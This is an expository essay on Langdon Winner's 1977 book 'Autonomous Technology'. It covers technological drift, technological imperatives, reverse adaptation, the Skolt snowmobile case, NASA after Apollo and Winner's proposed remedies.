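# Langdon Winner's Autonomous Technology and the idea of technics out of control

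## The idea of uncontrolled technology before 1977

"Autonomous technology" refers to the belief that technology has slipped out of human control and follows its own course. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner traced that belief through two centuries of literature, science and social thought and asked what truth there was in it. He did not think that machines have wills, but he suspected that people who complained of runaway technology had noticed something real about modern societies that the usual ways of talking about politics left out.

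Winner studied political theory at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1960s and received his doctorate there in 1973. In his preface, he traces the book to the campus conflicts of those years (pp. ix-x). Berkeley's leaders had defined the university as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service, and Winner came to see it as a small model of the politics he later described. In December 1964 he heard the student activist Mario Savio, speaking on the steps of Sproul Hall, urge the crowd to throw their bodies on the gears of "the machine" and make it stop. The speech gave Winner his first glimpse of the subject, but it also left him with a difficulty, because he had considerable affection for the university he was being urged to stop.

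### A claim that looked bizarre

Part of the trouble was the word "technology". Webster's dictionary of 1909 defined it as the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. By 1961 the same dictionary defined it as all the means by which a people supplies itself with material goods, and Winner thought even this was too narrow for the way people used the word (pp. 8-9). He warned that a word used for everything soon means nothing. He therefore divided technics, the whole field of tools, methods and technical organizations, into four parts (pp. 11-12). *Apparatus* is the physical equipment, such as tools, machines, weapons and gadgets. *Technique* is people's methodical skills, procedures and routines. *Organization* covers social arrangements built for technical ends, such as factories, bureaucracies, armies and research teams. A *network* is a large system that links people and apparatus over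 great distances. Someone who says that technology is out of control may mean any of these, and often the complaint is about a bureaucracy and has little to do with machines.

Winner opens the first chapter by noting that the claim that technology is out of control seems "patently bizarre", yet serious people kept making it (p. 13). Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum physics, wrote that the spread of technical civilization had passed beyond any human control and resembled a biological process. The biologist René Dubos held that technology could not escape control in theory but was doing so in practice. The philosopher Martin Heidegger thought its forces had outgrown man's capacity to decide (p. 14). Even Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner rejects the excuse but is interested that European and American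 readers found it intelligible (p. 15).

Winner attributes the belief to the failure of three ordinary assumptions, that people understand what they have made, that they control it, and that tools are neutral, so that good or harm depends on the user (p. 25). These assumptions suit a carpenter with a chisel but suit a modern society much less well, because technical knowledge there is so finely divided that each person grasps a small piece of it and an expert in one field is a layman in the next. Many reports of autonomous technology amount to the complaint "I do not understand what is happening around me" (p. 28), but a person's failure to understand events does not show that nobody is in charge. George Kateb and Seymour Melman had already objected to describing technology as autonomous, and Winner grants that their objections make a good deal of sense (pp. 17-18).

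Winner still kept the word "autonomy" because it is a political and moral term before it is an engineering one. To be autonomous is to govern oneself. In Immanuel Kant's philosophy, the will is autonomous when it follows moral laws it gives itself, and heteronomous when external laws, such as the causal laws of nature, rule it. Winner applies the contrast to technology (p. 16). If technology is autonomous, no external law governs it, not even human will, which one would expect to do so. The ordinary relation of subject and object is then reversed, and people follow laws they did not make.

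### Ellul's autonomous technique

Winner took the idea most directly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose main work on the subject appeared in French in 1954 and in English, as *The Technological Society*, in 1964. Ellul used the term *la technique* far more broadly than Winner used "technique". He meant the totality of rational methods that have reached absolute efficiency, for a given stage of development, in every field of human activity (p. 9). Assembly lines, filing systems, advertising campaigns and methods of teaching children to read are all technique in this sense.

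*Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, sets out at length the steps in his argument that technique has become autonomous. First, efficiency replaces tradition, feeling and moral judgment as the test of how to do things. Each successful method then creates new problems that call for further technical solutions, so technique grows out of its own results, a process Ellul called self-augmentation. The methods also depend on one another, so nobody can alter one without forcing changes in many others. Finally, education, propaganda, advertising and entertainment serve as what Ellul called "human techniques", which fit individuals to the system and compensate them for dull work and a hurried life. The same system shapes the aims of leaders. Ellul therefore concludes that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy," which Winner reads as a one-for-one exchange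 (p. 16).

Ellul gives a powerful description of how methods spread, but his account of causes is incomplete. *Technique and Control* points out that he plays down the governments and firms that pay for innovation. The Allied armies' demand for faster ballistic calculations in the Second World War drove the first development of the computer, and the American defense department later built the network from which the internet grew. Elizabeth Eisenstein's history of printing similarly describes how churches, states, merchants and scholars each used the press for purposes they already had.

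Winner removes most of the mystery from self-augmentation by tracing it to the daily work of thousands of scientists and engineers, who are supported by some of society's most cherished beliefs (p. 72). They continue because stopping seems pointless. Heisenberg recalled arguing, in a conversation among German physicists after Hiroshima, that if Otto Hahn had not discovered the fission of uranium, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later (pp. 69-70). Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1947 that suppressing his work would only hand it to the least responsible engineers (pp. 70-71). J. Robert Oppenheimer told a security board in 1954 that he had dropped his doubts about developing the hydrogen bomb when the design of 1951 proved "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" (p. 73). Winner knew of one exception, a moratorium that molecular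 biologists declared on part of their DNA research in 1974 and 1975, but it did not last.

He adds that none of this makes any outcome absolutely inevitable. Rivalry, curiosity and professional reward are enough to produce the steady advance that Ellul described, and people could in principle change each of them.

Other writers of the period explained the problem differently. Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, believed that the West had abandoned an older, humane tradition of technics for the "megamachine", a social order that treats human beings as its parts, and that only something like a religious conversion would undo it (pp. 4-5). Herbert Marcuse, the German-American philosopher of *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), argued that technical rationality had itself become a form of domination that absorbed opposition by satisfying the needs it had created. The economist John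 Kenneth Galbraith concluded that power in the large corporation had passed to the "technostructure", the specialists whose knowledge its decisions require. He warned Americans that they were becoming servants, in thought as well as in action, of a machine they had made to serve them (p. 14).

### What determinism claims

Behind these diagnoses stands an older doctrine, technological determinism. Winner begins with a sense of the word that nobody should find alarming. Every working technology determines something, because its use lies in giving a definite form to materials or to conduct (p. 75). The controversial doctrine goes much further. In its strong form it rests on two hypotheses (p. 76):

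1. The technical base of a society is the fundamental condition that affects all its patterns of life.
2. Changes in technology are the single most important source of change in society.

Few thinkers have defended both without reserve, but the anthropologist Leslie White did. He pictured culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top. He held that technology determines the form of social systems, and that the two together determine the content of philosophy.

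The standard objections are of two kinds, methodological and moral. The methodological objection is that climate, religion, markets, population and political structure all affect a society, and no one has a way of showing that technology outweighs them. Culture also shapes technology. Japanese tools bear the marks of Japanese culture and differ from Italian tools that do much the same job. Some inventions also had little effect on society. Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, but the ancient world used the engine as a toy and the cart to wheel gods onto the stage (pp. 73-74). The moral objection, which Winner calls voluntarist, is that people choose their technologies, and a new device, in a phrase he quotes, "merely opens a door" (p. 77).

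Winner accepts the point about method but does not think it settles much. Showing that technology is not the primary cause of everything does not explain how railroads, electrification or mass communications shaped the particular societies that adopted them. He complains that scholars who make their one point against determinism then treat the whole subject as taboo (p. 77). He disagrees more deeply with the voluntarist. The image of the open door assumes that somebody stood in front of it, saw what lay beyond and made a decision, but whether and how often this happens is an empirical question.

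### What Winner keeps from Marx

Winner turns to Karl Marx for help (pp. 77-86). Marx divided a society's production into *forces of production* and *relations of production*. Winner takes the forces to cover physical technology and the energy and labor that put it to work. The relations are the division of labor and, with it, property and class. Marx held that changes in the forces change the relations. His best-known statement of this is that the hand mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam mill a society with an industrial capitalist. Marx also allowed for a circle, in which new machines lead to a finer division of labor, which in turn leads to new machines (p. 80).

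Winner thinks this theory has failed as a science that predicts the course of history (p. 82), but he keeps three observations that do not depend on it. One is that each generation inherits its productive forces from the one before. It could in principle review them and choose again, but nobody thinks to do so (p. 83). Another is that technology reshapes need. At a certain stage the general need to move about becomes the need for a car or an airline, and soap became a necessity only after industry learned to make it in bulk (p. 84).

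The third observation answers the voluntarist directly. Marx did not deny that free choice was possible, but he doubted that people often had occasion for it, because most change in working life takes shape through adaptation, "behind the backs" of those involved (p. 85). Winner gives the example of supertankers. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of them, and engineers chose the design. But when one breaks up and fouls a beach, decades of technical and social change have contributed to the event. Nobody asked the people who live there, so it would be odd to tell them that they chose the ship, the corporation or the wreck (p. 86). A few people make choices that bind many others, and beyond those choices, many partial adjustments add up to a result that no one intended. Winner later develops this last point into his idea of technological drift.

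### The snowmobile in Finnish Lapland

Winner's fullest example, the arrival of the snowmobile among the Skolt, is small in scale (pp. 86-88). The Skolt are a Sámi people (older writers say Lapps) who lost their home territory when Finland ceded it to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. One group resettled around Sevettijärvi in the far north of Finland. Itkonen reports in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi* (2018) that every household there still drew on reindeer for its livelihood in 1951. Winner relies on a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who worked there before and after the snowmobile arrived.

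In Winner's telling, the Skolt chose the snowmobile because it made herding faster, but they did not choose the changes that followed. Herders no longer needed to stay with their animals through the winter, so tame reindeer went wild and only a motorized drive could bring them in. The number of reindeer fell sharply, as did the number of families able to take part in herding. Families needed cash for the snowmobile, fuel and repairs, and many could raise it only by selling stock. Those who were good with machines and money prospered. Others, including some masters of the old skills, became wage laborers or found themselves "unemployed", a condition their culture had not known. Winner writes that an egalitarian society became hierarchical almost overnight (p. 87).

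Pelto's own work supports Winner's main account but corrects some of the details. Müller-Wille and Pelto's *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* (1971) deals mostly with Kaldoaivi, a neighboring herding district. Snowmobiles there replaced sleds pulled by reindeer, not by dogs as Winner writes. He also writes that snowmobiles let herders do the annual roundup in a single operation, but in Kaldoaivi they made roundups more frequent, from one or two main ones a season to six in 1968-69.

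The causes and extent of the herds' decline are less certain. Winner suggests that the stampedes of motorized roundups "possibly" strained pregnant females. Weather also did some of the damage, at least in a neighboring area, where Müller-Wille and Pelto record that several hundred reindeer starved in the spring of 1968 after an exceptionally hard winter. Helle and Jaakkola, in *Transitions in herd management of semi-domesticated reindeer in northern Finland* (2008), judge the official counts of the 1960s to be clear underestimates, because herders could not find all the scattered animals or drive the confused ones as far as the corrals. Some of the missing reindeer may therefore have been alive in the forest, though their owners could not mark or sell them.

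The evidence from Kaldoaivi on winners and losers is more precise than Winner's summary. The first four herders to buy snowmobiles, late in 1962, were wealthy and influential. A machine cost between $1,000 and $1,400 in 1969, and the advantage it gave its owners left other herders to take on heavy debt or give up herding. *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, by Helander-Renvall, draws on Pelto's 1973 book for the first purchase and on a separate study by Pelto and Müller-Wille for the later numbers. A schoolteacher bought the first Ski-Doo in late 1961, mainly for fishing trips and hauling wood. The northern districts had 60 machines by 1963-64 and 335 a couple of years later. The last man in the area to travel by reindeer sled was seventy when he too bought a snowmobile. The first four herders were free to choose, but those who came later could refuse only by giving up herding, a difference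 that the image of the open door hides. The four were already rich before they bought, so at least in Kaldoaivi the machine widened an existing gap.

Local conditions also contributed to the change. Helander-Renvall, arguing against single-cause explanations, notes that Kaldoaivi had open, treeless country that suited the snowmobile, a repair garage and a bank that lent to buyers. By 2002 only a quarter of the Skolt in Sevettijärvi still lived partly or wholly from reindeer, which Itkonen blames on state subsidies that favored large herds as well as the cost of machinery. Nakada (2021) compared four groups of herders in the Russian republic of Sakha and found that such a transformation does not necessarily follow wherever snowmobiles arrive. This is evidence against both hypotheses of strong determinism. Pelto himself had rejected both "techno-economic determinism" and the opposite view that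 culture was the cause. Winner agreed with him, but did not conclude that the Skolt had therefore chosen their new society. He argued that they had chosen a faster way to gather reindeer, and that most of what followed was adaptation to the conditions it created (p. 88).

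## The 1977 argument: drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

The Skolt did not choose most of the changes the snowmobile brought, but no law of history forced them on the Skolt either. Winner calls this kind of change technological drift, which results from many separate innovations whose combined effects nobody chose or controls (pp. 88-89). He starts from the economist Robert Heilbroner's view that technological determinism is a problem of one historical period, in which people have released the forces of technical change but have only rudimentary means of guiding them. On this view, determinism would cease to be true if those means improved.

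### Drift and the lateness of politics

Drift begins with ordinary decisions. A company or agency develops a technology for a narrow purpose and judges it by that purpose. Once in use, the technology interacts with many others developed in the same way, and together they have effects that no person or institution anticipated. Except in cases of extreme danger, almost nobody has the means to regulate the combined result (p. 89). Each user still controls his own device, but that does little to help the people who must live with the effects of all the devices together.

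Winner thinks drift is especially awkward for American pluralism, the theory of democracy that runs from James Madison to the political scientists David Truman and Robert Dahl. Pluralists expect people to recognize their interests, form groups to defend them and compete with other groups for scarce resources. But people cannot organize against an effect they do not know about. Many learned that pollution, noise or the new information technology threatened their health or privacy only after the damage had begun. By then the effects have taken hold, some irreversibly, and a new interest group can do little more than ask for compensation or a fairer share of the benefits (pp. 89-90). Winner calls this "barndoor closure", as in shutting the barn door after the horses have gone.

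Reformers of the period proposed to study the effects of new technologies in advance and alert the people affected. Winner doubted that more research would be enough, partly because nobody can foresee some effects. Charles Babbage had no idea what later generations would do with calculating machines, and Philo Farnsworth had only a limited sense of what his television tube would mean for society (p. 92). The difficulty was known in antiquity, when the Athenian statesman Solon warned that nobody can tell how an action will end. The philosopher Hannah Arendt explained that this is because every act provokes reactions, which provoke others, with no natural stopping point (pp. 93-97).

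By contrast, people could have anticipated the rise of city noise and limited it before it became a health hazard, but they did not (p. 97). Winner thinks societies could also have foreseen and avoided much pollution, congestion and unemployment. But his examples had all become notorious by the 1970s, and he offers no way to tell beforehand which harms are foreseeable, so hindsight may make more harms seem foreseeable than actually were.

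To explain why people let foreseeable harms happen, Winner reexamines the phrase "unintended consequences". Such consequences, he writes, are "not not intended" (p. 97). Nobody aimed at the harm, but the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent it. He also suspects that people leave their plans open in this way on purpose. They expect a technology to do more than they planned, and they value it partly for the useful surprises. The world would be much poorer if every device achieved only its stated purpose. Industrial societies therefore count on the good surprises and accept the bad ones as necessary evils (p. 98).

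Winner calls the resulting pattern "a voluntary determinism" (p. 99). People follow a course that nobody laid out, but they have accepted it, and it serves them as long as they do not ask too early where it leads. Asking in advance what the computer would mean for civilized life, and planning its effects, would have gone against the way modern societies normally proceed. Children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists treated its effects on them as a legitimate question (p. 100).

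This makes drift a political failure, because a society that permits it could stop doing so. Winner's claim is therefore much weaker than strong determinism and is compatible with inventors and buyers choosing freely.

### The technological imperative

Some of the changes that accompany a technology are requirements rather than side effects. Winner defines the technological imperative as the demand that a technology's surroundings be rearranged so that it can work (p. 100). A car is of little use without highways, fuel and repair shops, and each of these has requirements of its own. A society that has chosen a means must therefore supply "the entire set of means to the means" (p. 101). Winner compares a machine that does not work because someone ignored a technical requirement to an absurd conclusion reached by breaking the rules of inference.

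A new technique can even create a scarcity. Hearts were not scarce until surgeons learned to transplant them (p. 101). Winner quotes the historian David Landes on how the industrial revolution created new needs on a larger scale. Textile machinery needed coal and steam engines, the engines and machines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. Transporting all these goods encouraged the building of railroads and steamships, which needed more iron and fuel (p. 102). Sometimes people rearrange society before the technology arrives. Governments that wanted to industrialize studied the countries that had already done so and tried to put the "preconditions" in place first, including changes in family ties and in the way people judged one another (pp. 103-104).

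The imperative also carries moral force. Once people rely on electricity for the basic activities of life, they feel they must have as many power plants as it takes, and anyone who objects seems malicious, stupid or mad (p. 102). Winner concludes that even a clear-sighted choice may be blind, because nobody knows at the outset everything it will require (p. 104). He thinks this also happens outside technology, and compares it to having a child.

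An imperative of this kind is always conditional. A town that decided to have fewer cars would need fewer roads. Winner's argument requires only that such a decision becomes harder as daily life depends more on the car. But people easily forget the condition and speak of a "need" for electricity as if the amount were fixed, when it depends partly on what electricity costs and what people have learned to do with it.

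### Reverse adaptation

In the usual picture of tool use, a person starts with an end, chooses a suitable means, uses it and judges the result by the original end (p. 228). Few people in a modern society experience the whole sequence. The worker takes part at one stage, and the consumer receives the product without any say in its purpose or design. Winner argues that under these conditions, human ends are often adjusted to match the character of the available means. He calls this *reverse adaptation* (p. 229). One example is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which treated reading as taking in as much information per minute as possible, although a slow reader may be the one who stops to think (p. 230).

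Winner writes that nobody claims the car drives itself, and even Ellul insisted that people are present at each step, wanting, thinking and deciding (pp. 227-228). Winner also accepts that markets influence which inventions appear (p. 236). He is concerned with what happens to people's purposes when they live and work among technical systems whose standards they have absorbed.

In his clearest case, standardized testing, a device for checking whether schools had met their goals began to define those goals (pp. 234-235). American colleges wanted to know how well applicants had learned, but a computer-scored examination could record only what students could show in four hours of filling in squares with a pencil. Students and teachers soon learned what counted, and many high-school seniors spent much of their time practicing what the test rewarded. Writing, which the test did not measure, seemed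 to be in decline. In 1976 an official of the College Board, which ran the examinations, reported that teachers expected schools to stop valuing writing unless the basic test required it.

Later research found the same process on a much larger scale. ASCD's *High Stakes Testing Narrows the Curriculum* describes Au's 2007 synthesis of 49 studies, more than 80 percent of which found changes in curriculum content. Valli and Buese studied a large urban district from 2001 to 2005 and concluded that the content of the tests had in effect become the learning goals. The social scientist Donald Campbell had stated the general rule in 1976. As Education Next's *A Gloomy Perspective on High-Stakes Testing* explains, Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt both the number and the activity it is supposed to monitor. Brookings' *The costs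 of misusing test based accountability in schools* lists results including misleading coaching, cheating and manipulation of which students take the test.

The evidence also suggests a limit to Winner's explanation. According to ASCD, teaching followed the test more closely where the stakes for educators were higher, especially in low-performing schools threatened with sanctions. The form of the test determined which skills counted, but lawmakers and officials set the penalties for bad scores. Because they could also reduce those penalties, this kind of reverse adaptation is easier to undo than Winner's general account implies.

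### Five patterns in large systems

Winner then applies the idea to whole industries and agencies (pp. 238-242). A large technical system depends on suppliers, customers, laws and other systems. Its managers cannot leave these to chance, so they plan, and successful planning means gaining control over things that used to lie outside the organization. The goals that society sets are one more source of uncertainty, and managers have a reason to control them as well. Winner often writes as if "the system" itself did all this, but he specifies that he means large organizations of people and equipment, "with human beings fully present, acting, and thinking" (p. 242). He describes five patterns:

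1. Organizations control their markets. Galbraith had described three methods: a firm can take over its suppliers or outlets, use its size to dictate prices, or fix prices and amounts through long contracts (pp. 242-243).
2. They control the political bodies that are supposed to regulate them. Railroads, oil companies and public utilities all did so, and a public agency such as the Army Corps of Engineers could largely set its own tasks (pp. 243-244).
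3. They look for a new mission when they have completed the old one or it has lost its point (pp. 244-246).
4. They shape the needs they serve, chiefly through advertising and product design. Winner refuses to call these needs false, because the people who have them feel them as strongly as any others. He says only that the needs are not autonomous (pp. 246-248).
5. They announce a crisis that calls for their own expansion. The crisis may be a threat, such as a "gap" between American and foreign weapons, or a shortage, as of electricity. Nobody has to lie, because outsiders rarely have the information to question how the organization has selected its facts (pp. 248-250).

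The patterns can occur together. Power companies in the 1970s spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity, while warning the public of an energy crisis (p. 250). Winner hypothesizes that reverse adaptation becomes more important as large systems come to dominate more areas of life, but he does not claim that large organizations always behave in these ways or that such behavior is inherently wrong (p. 251).

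### NASA after the moon landings

NASA is Winner's main example of an organization in search of a mission (p. 245). After putting men on the moon, as President Kennedy had asked, it proposed a space shuttle, a new type of aircraft, expeditions to the planets and colonies in space. Winner noticed that the underlying argument for every project was that the country must not let the great aerospace team fall apart.

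Government papers show officials reasoning in this way. In *Future of NASA*, a memorandum from the White House budget office to President Nixon, Caspar Weinberger (1971) opposed deep cuts to the agency. He argued that the shuttle and a nuclear rocket would keep valuable, "hard-to-employ-elsewhere" scientists and technicians at work, and that NASA's teams would be very difficult to reassemble later. He also thought canceling the next moon flights would suggest that America's best years were over. Nixon agreed and approved a plan to keep NASA's budget at about $3.3 to $3.4 billion by cutting other programs. An account of the shuttle from the IBM Center for The Business of Government treats the search for a mission as sound management. It says that the head of a technological agency has a basic duty to keep the agency alive and must therefore sell "the next big mission", as NASA's administrator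 Thomas Paine tried to do after the moon landing.

The shuttle's history fits the idea of reverse adaptation better than Winner's short account shows. NASA's *President Nixon Establishes Space Task Group to Chart Post-Apollo Plans* records that the agency's planners added a shuttle to their proposals in June 1969 to support a space station, which they hoped to have by 1975. That September, the Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) called the achievements of Apollo "only a beginning". The group, a presidential committee on which Paine sat, offered Nixon three plans, the most ambitious of which included a Mars expedition in the 1980s. Nixon adopted none of them, but in January 1972 he approved the shuttle without approving the station it was meant to supply. President Reagan approved a station twelve years later.

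The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of the program, recounts the government's internal argument over the shuttle. On New Year's Eve 1971, the budget office asked why a few station modules for the mid-1980s should determine the shuttle's size. NASA replied with a list of other cargoes, many of them military or scientific, that also needed the space. William Lilly, the agency's chief budget officer, later recalled that every answer to the budget office had to pass through him, which is close to the control of information that Winner describes in his fifth pattern. Nixon plainly expressed a technological imperative when he met NASA's leaders to announce the program. He agreed that the shuttle was a good investment, but added that the country would have to build it even if it were not, because space flight was here to stay.

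Yet NASA lost most of what it asked for. Its budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and it canceled three moon flights in 1970. The lunar base and the Mars expedition never happened. Weinberger told Nixon that officials were cutting NASA because they could, while spending on items such as welfare and interest on the national debt was beyond their control. Winner's theory suggests why the agency was so easy to cut. He expects the heaviest demands to come from systems that supply essentials such as electricity, water and transportation (p. 259), and few people's daily lives depended on another trip to the moon. NASA is therefore good evidence that organizations look for new purposes to keep themselves going, but it does little to show that they can make a society accept those purposes.

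### What governs

Writers on technocracy had usually asked who governs, and expected to find scientists and engineers taking over from politicians. Researchers who looked for this new elite found mixed evidence (pp. 257-258). Winner thought it more important to ask *what* governs (p. 173). The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, a commentary on the book, concludes from this that a political order can be technocratic without rule by experts, which never arrived in the form its prophets had imagined.

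In Winner's revised sense, technocracy exists where a whole society faces technological imperatives and reverse-adapted goals as overwhelming necessities (p. 258). Any intelligent, well-informed official would then make much the same decisions. They would need no special training, since even senators and voters can see that jobs and the supply of electricity are at stake (p. 261). Weinberger, a budget official, made the case for NASA's technicians without being one of them. To the people involved, such decisions look like ordinary political realism, but technical circumstances have set the agenda, and largely the range of solutions, before anyone deliberates (p. 262). Winner calls this the theory of technological politics.

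Here Winner breaks with Ellul, who had predicted that technical systems would link up until only the state could coordinate them, with a small elite of planners in charge (pp. 253-257). Organization theorists had already objected that large enterprises are less centralized in practice than on paper. Winner gives this objection only limited weight, because most powerful organizations still tried to run themselves from the center. He ridicules the hope that efficiency would bring democracy without a struggle, calling it a "self-storming Bastille" (p. 255).

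Winner's own objection follows from reverse adaptation. Before all systems could merge into one, there would be many large ones, each practiced in controlling its surroundings, including the government, and each with good reason to resist a takeover. Such organizations ask the state for contracts, subsidies and favorable laws, but they do not necessarily give up control of their affairs in return (p. 261). He therefore expects power to be dispersed among these systems, which would make demands on the state. Some of them, such as NASA, are public agencies, so "the state" here must mean central authorities such as the president and the legislature.

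Winner acknowledges that Marxists would say these supposed necessities are the work of a ruling class that has learned to present its interests as everyone's needs (p. 263). He replies that people of any class or ideology who held the same offices would have to take roughly the same steps to maintain the same systems (pp. 263-264). He offers his theory as a supplement to accounts based on class or interest groups, and suggests how to test it against the traditional view of technology as a tool, but does not do so himself (p. 252).

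The shuttle decision lends some support to both sides. In 1971 the White House looked for ways to put the aerospace industry to work on domestic problems, including through high-speed rail, but gave up by Christmas. The National Space Society's history calls the shuttle that followed an "election-year gift" to the industry, which explains the decision by political interest. But by then the budget office, the program's main opponent, had proposed a smaller shuttle of its own, even though one of its economists still judged the existing Titan III rocket more cost-effective. In the final weeks the budget office and the program's supporters were arguing mainly about the size of the vehicle.

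## Winner's remedies and the disputes that followed

If everyone who takes office must meet much the same technical demands, electing different people will change little. In his last chapter, Winner therefore looks for a remedy in how people make technologies and live with them afterward. He starts with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

### An abandoned creation

Winner expected some readers to dismiss his inquiry as "Frankensteinian", and he asks whether they mean the book or the movie (p. 306). In the films, an assistant steals a criminal's brain, the monster goes on a rampage and the townspeople hunt it down, none of which happens in the novel. There, Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life and flees the laboratory in fright. The creature, still harmless, finds him in his bedroom, smiles and tries to speak, and Victor runs again (pp. 308-309). Left alone, it learns to talk by listening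 to a family in the forest and teaches itself to read. When the two meet in the Alps more than two years later, the creature asks for a place among human beings. They agree on a companion instead, but Victor tears her apart half finished because he fears the pair would breed. The creature kills Victor's bride in revenge (pp. 309-311).

Winner takes *Frankenstein* to be about the plight of things that people have created "but not in a context of sufficient care" (p. 313). Victor made no provision for his creature's life in society and then tried to forget it. Winner thinks modern societies treat their technologies in much the same way, and he traces this habit to people's desire for devices that let them stop thinking about a task. They use electricity, for example, without understanding how it reaches them. In this sense technology is a "license to forget" (p. 315). Winner does not consider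 it evil, and he grants that on the whole it has served people well.

The comparison with Frankenstein is weakest on responsibility. Victor worked alone and knew what he had made. In technological drift, many separate innovators contribute to a result that none of them designed, so no single person is to blame. Winner writes that Victor's problems have become those of a whole culture (p. 313), but this does not settle who should have cared for the technology.

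### Technology as legislation

Winner divides the reformers of the 1970s into two groups (pp. 317-323). The larger group wanted to predict the harmful effects of technology, put a price on them and distribute the costs more fairly. Its members assumed that technology needed legislation. The smaller group included the founders of communes, free schools and worker-managed factories, as well as designers of small-scale "appropriate" technology. Winner found their efforts "disjointed and feeble" but thought they had understood something more important, that "technology in a true sense is legislation" (p. 323).

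Winner argues that technical arrangements, like laws, set the terms on which people live together. Residents of a town laid out for cars are about as bound to drive as they would be if a law required it. Each new system adds to a kind of unwritten constitution, usually without public debate. Winner compares this to the founders of the United States sleeping through the convention of 1787 (p. 324). The word "somnambulism", which he prefers to "determinism", implies that this condition can end. He concludes that different political ideals need different technologies, so a society that wants self-governing citizens has to build systems suited to self-government (p. 325).

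Winner was reluctant to say what such systems would look like. He presents his proposals as things he "could" say if he wanted to seem useful (p. 326). People would look for new kinds of technology, and those who had to live with the results would take a direct part in planning, building and controlling them. He adds three rules for design (pp. 326-327):

1. Technologies should have a scale and structure that nonexperts can understand immediately.
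2. They should have "a high degree of flexibility and mutability", so that they do not fix people's lives in a permanent pattern.
3. People should judge technologies by how much dependency they foster, and count those that create more of it as inferior.

Winner also wanted to revive an ancient sense of which means suit a situation. Modern societies tend to adopt a device as soon as someone shows it has a narrow use, and he wanted them to be able to refuse it (p. 327).

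The rules leave hard choices open. A city water system makes people heavily dependent on engineers they will never meet, but it also keeps them healthy, and Winner does not say how to weigh the health against the dependency. He himself doubted whether anyone could carry out the proposals. Existing technologies already occupy the space and use the resources that new ones would need, and there is no body of knowledge about how to build differently (p. 328). The counterculture of the 1960s had tried to change consciousness first and left the technical structures as they were, and Winner writes that the main result was that managers began to wear bell-bottoms and medallions (p. 329).

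### Taking systems apart to learn

Winner developed his next idea in response to a reassurance from Glenn Seaborg, a nuclear chemist who had led the US Atomic Energy Commission, that human beings could tear down or modify technology at will. Winner called this "almost pure fantasy" because societies add to their technologies and hardly ever dismantle them (pp. 329-330). But he wondered what they might learn if they did. He used the term *epistemological Luddism* for taking a technological system apart, or disconnecting it for a time, to find out what it does for people and to them (p. 330).

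The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines during the industrial revolution. Winner credits them with two sensible questions, whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work (p. 331). He wanted to study the habits that form around a device, the relations a technique imposes between people, and how large networks shape everyday life, without smashing anything or putting anyone in danger. A group might agree to live without cars, television or telephones for a while. The members would record their discomforts as data, much as a doctor might observe an addict in withdrawal, and then decide whether they wanted the technology back and on what terms (pp. 331-332). A school, factory or public agency could similarly disconnect part of its system before attempting a reform.

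The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann gives this proposal a mild reading. In *Epistemological Luddism* (2021), he treats it as a thought experiment that lets people see two worlds at once, one with a technology and one without it. He calls this a "dialectical image", a term he borrows from the critic Walter Benjamin for a picture whose parts do not fit together and so make a familiar world look questionable. He also quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner described the method as a set of "tiny, modest steps". Winner had for years asked his students to go one week without a technology they depended on and write down what happened.

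The exercise can teach a student much about her own habits. It is less informative about society, because a person who gives up the telephone while everyone else keeps theirs learns what it is like to be left out, rather than what it is like to live in a world without telephones. Learning that would take a larger experiment, and Winner proposes one in the 1977 book. He writes that "by far the most significant" form of Luddism would be to stop repairing systems as they break down (p. 333). His examples of systems that society props up include freeways, water supply, power and sewers. Two pages earlier he had promised not to endanger anyone, and it is hard to see how a city could let its sewers fail without doing so. The experiment would also require the authority to override the organizations that run these systems, which would resist according to his own theory. The method is therefore most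 practical where people can try it without anyone's permission.

### Technology assessment and its office

Washington chose a different remedy, *technology assessment*, which is the systematic study of new technologies and their likely effects. The National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering published reports calling for it in 1969, and Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise lawmakers. Bennett's *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization* notes that Winner published an essay the same year attacking the technology assessment movement as unable to deal with the deepest problems of technology and society.

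A group that included the physicist Harvey Brooks and the economist Herbert Simon had complained that no institution had the job of making the strongest case against a technical trend (pp. 90-91). Yet an Academy report repeatedly assured readers that it did not aim to "curb or restrain" technology, and that technology's benefits vastly outweighed its injuries. Winner calls such assurances a "ritual oath" (p. 99). He objects that assessors who take it can improve a society's forecasts but leave unchanged its commitment to letting innovation proceed and dealing with the results later.

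People also disagreed about what assessment was for. *Ethics in Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, distinguishes expert advice to lawmakers from an attempt to strengthen democratic control over technology. The office mostly gave advice. In *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, a 2020 prize speech, Winner (2021) recalls that it sponsored hundreds of studies with a small staff, while proposals to involve ordinary citizens never got far. At one meeting he attended, on the privacy of computer data, the experts sat at an inner rectangle of tables with observers around them. Many of the observers were from business, and their general view was that Congress should not limit the plans of profit-making firms.

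Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and closed the Office of Technology Assessment the next year. Winner blames the closure on the rise of free-market politics. According to Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, critics had called the office partisan, unfocused and often too slow to be useful. Even the AEI, a Washington policy institute generally friendly to free enterprise, counts the closure as an example of Congress depriving itself of expertise it needed.

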